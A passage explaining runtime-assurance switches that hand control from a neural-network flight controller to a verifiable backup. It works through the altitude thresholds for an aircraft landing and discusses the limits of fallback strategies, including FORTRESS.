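Since nobody can verify the network fully, another approach is to add a backup controller simple enough to verify mathematically, and a switch that selects which of the two is in control. Hodge and colleagues describe a version by Musau and colleagues, in which software calculates the states the system could reach in the next moments and switches to the backup if any of them might be unsafe.

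The switch has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose an aircraft descends at 10 feet a second and must stay above 50 feet until it reaches the runway. It loses 20 feet in the two seconds the backup takes to respond and another 15 in the three seconds it takes to level off, so the backup must take over by 85 feet. If the switch checks the altitude only once a second, it has to act at 95 feet, because the aircraft could drop another 10 feet before the next check.

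The switch triggers the same response at 95 feet whether the network's error came from a river, a road or something nobody has thought of, so the safety case does not have to list the possible causes. But the switch needs a reliable height measurement. If it takes the height from the same camera and database as the network, the same error can affect both. The proof also covers only the conditions in its model of the aircraft, so a stronger downdraught than the engineers assumed could make 95 feet too low.

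The greater difficulty is that the backup needs a safe state to reach. A robot arm can often stop and a car usually can, although the Cruise crash showed that what the car does after stopping also matters. An aircraft can break off its approach and climb away, but this only postpones the landing. With an hour's fuel left, it has an hour to find another way to land, and with a failed engine it may not be able to climb at all.

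Some researchers want software to invent a fallback when the prepared ones do not fit the situation. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, which uses large pre-trained models to plan a fallback for a robot in real time. FORTRESS counts a plan as safe if it avoids known kinds of failure, so the plan could still lead to an unknown kind.

On an aircraft without a pilot, the backup would eventually have to land the aircraft, so it would need its own way of finding the runway. Many large airports have radio beacons that could guide it, but Daedalean designed its system for runways without them.
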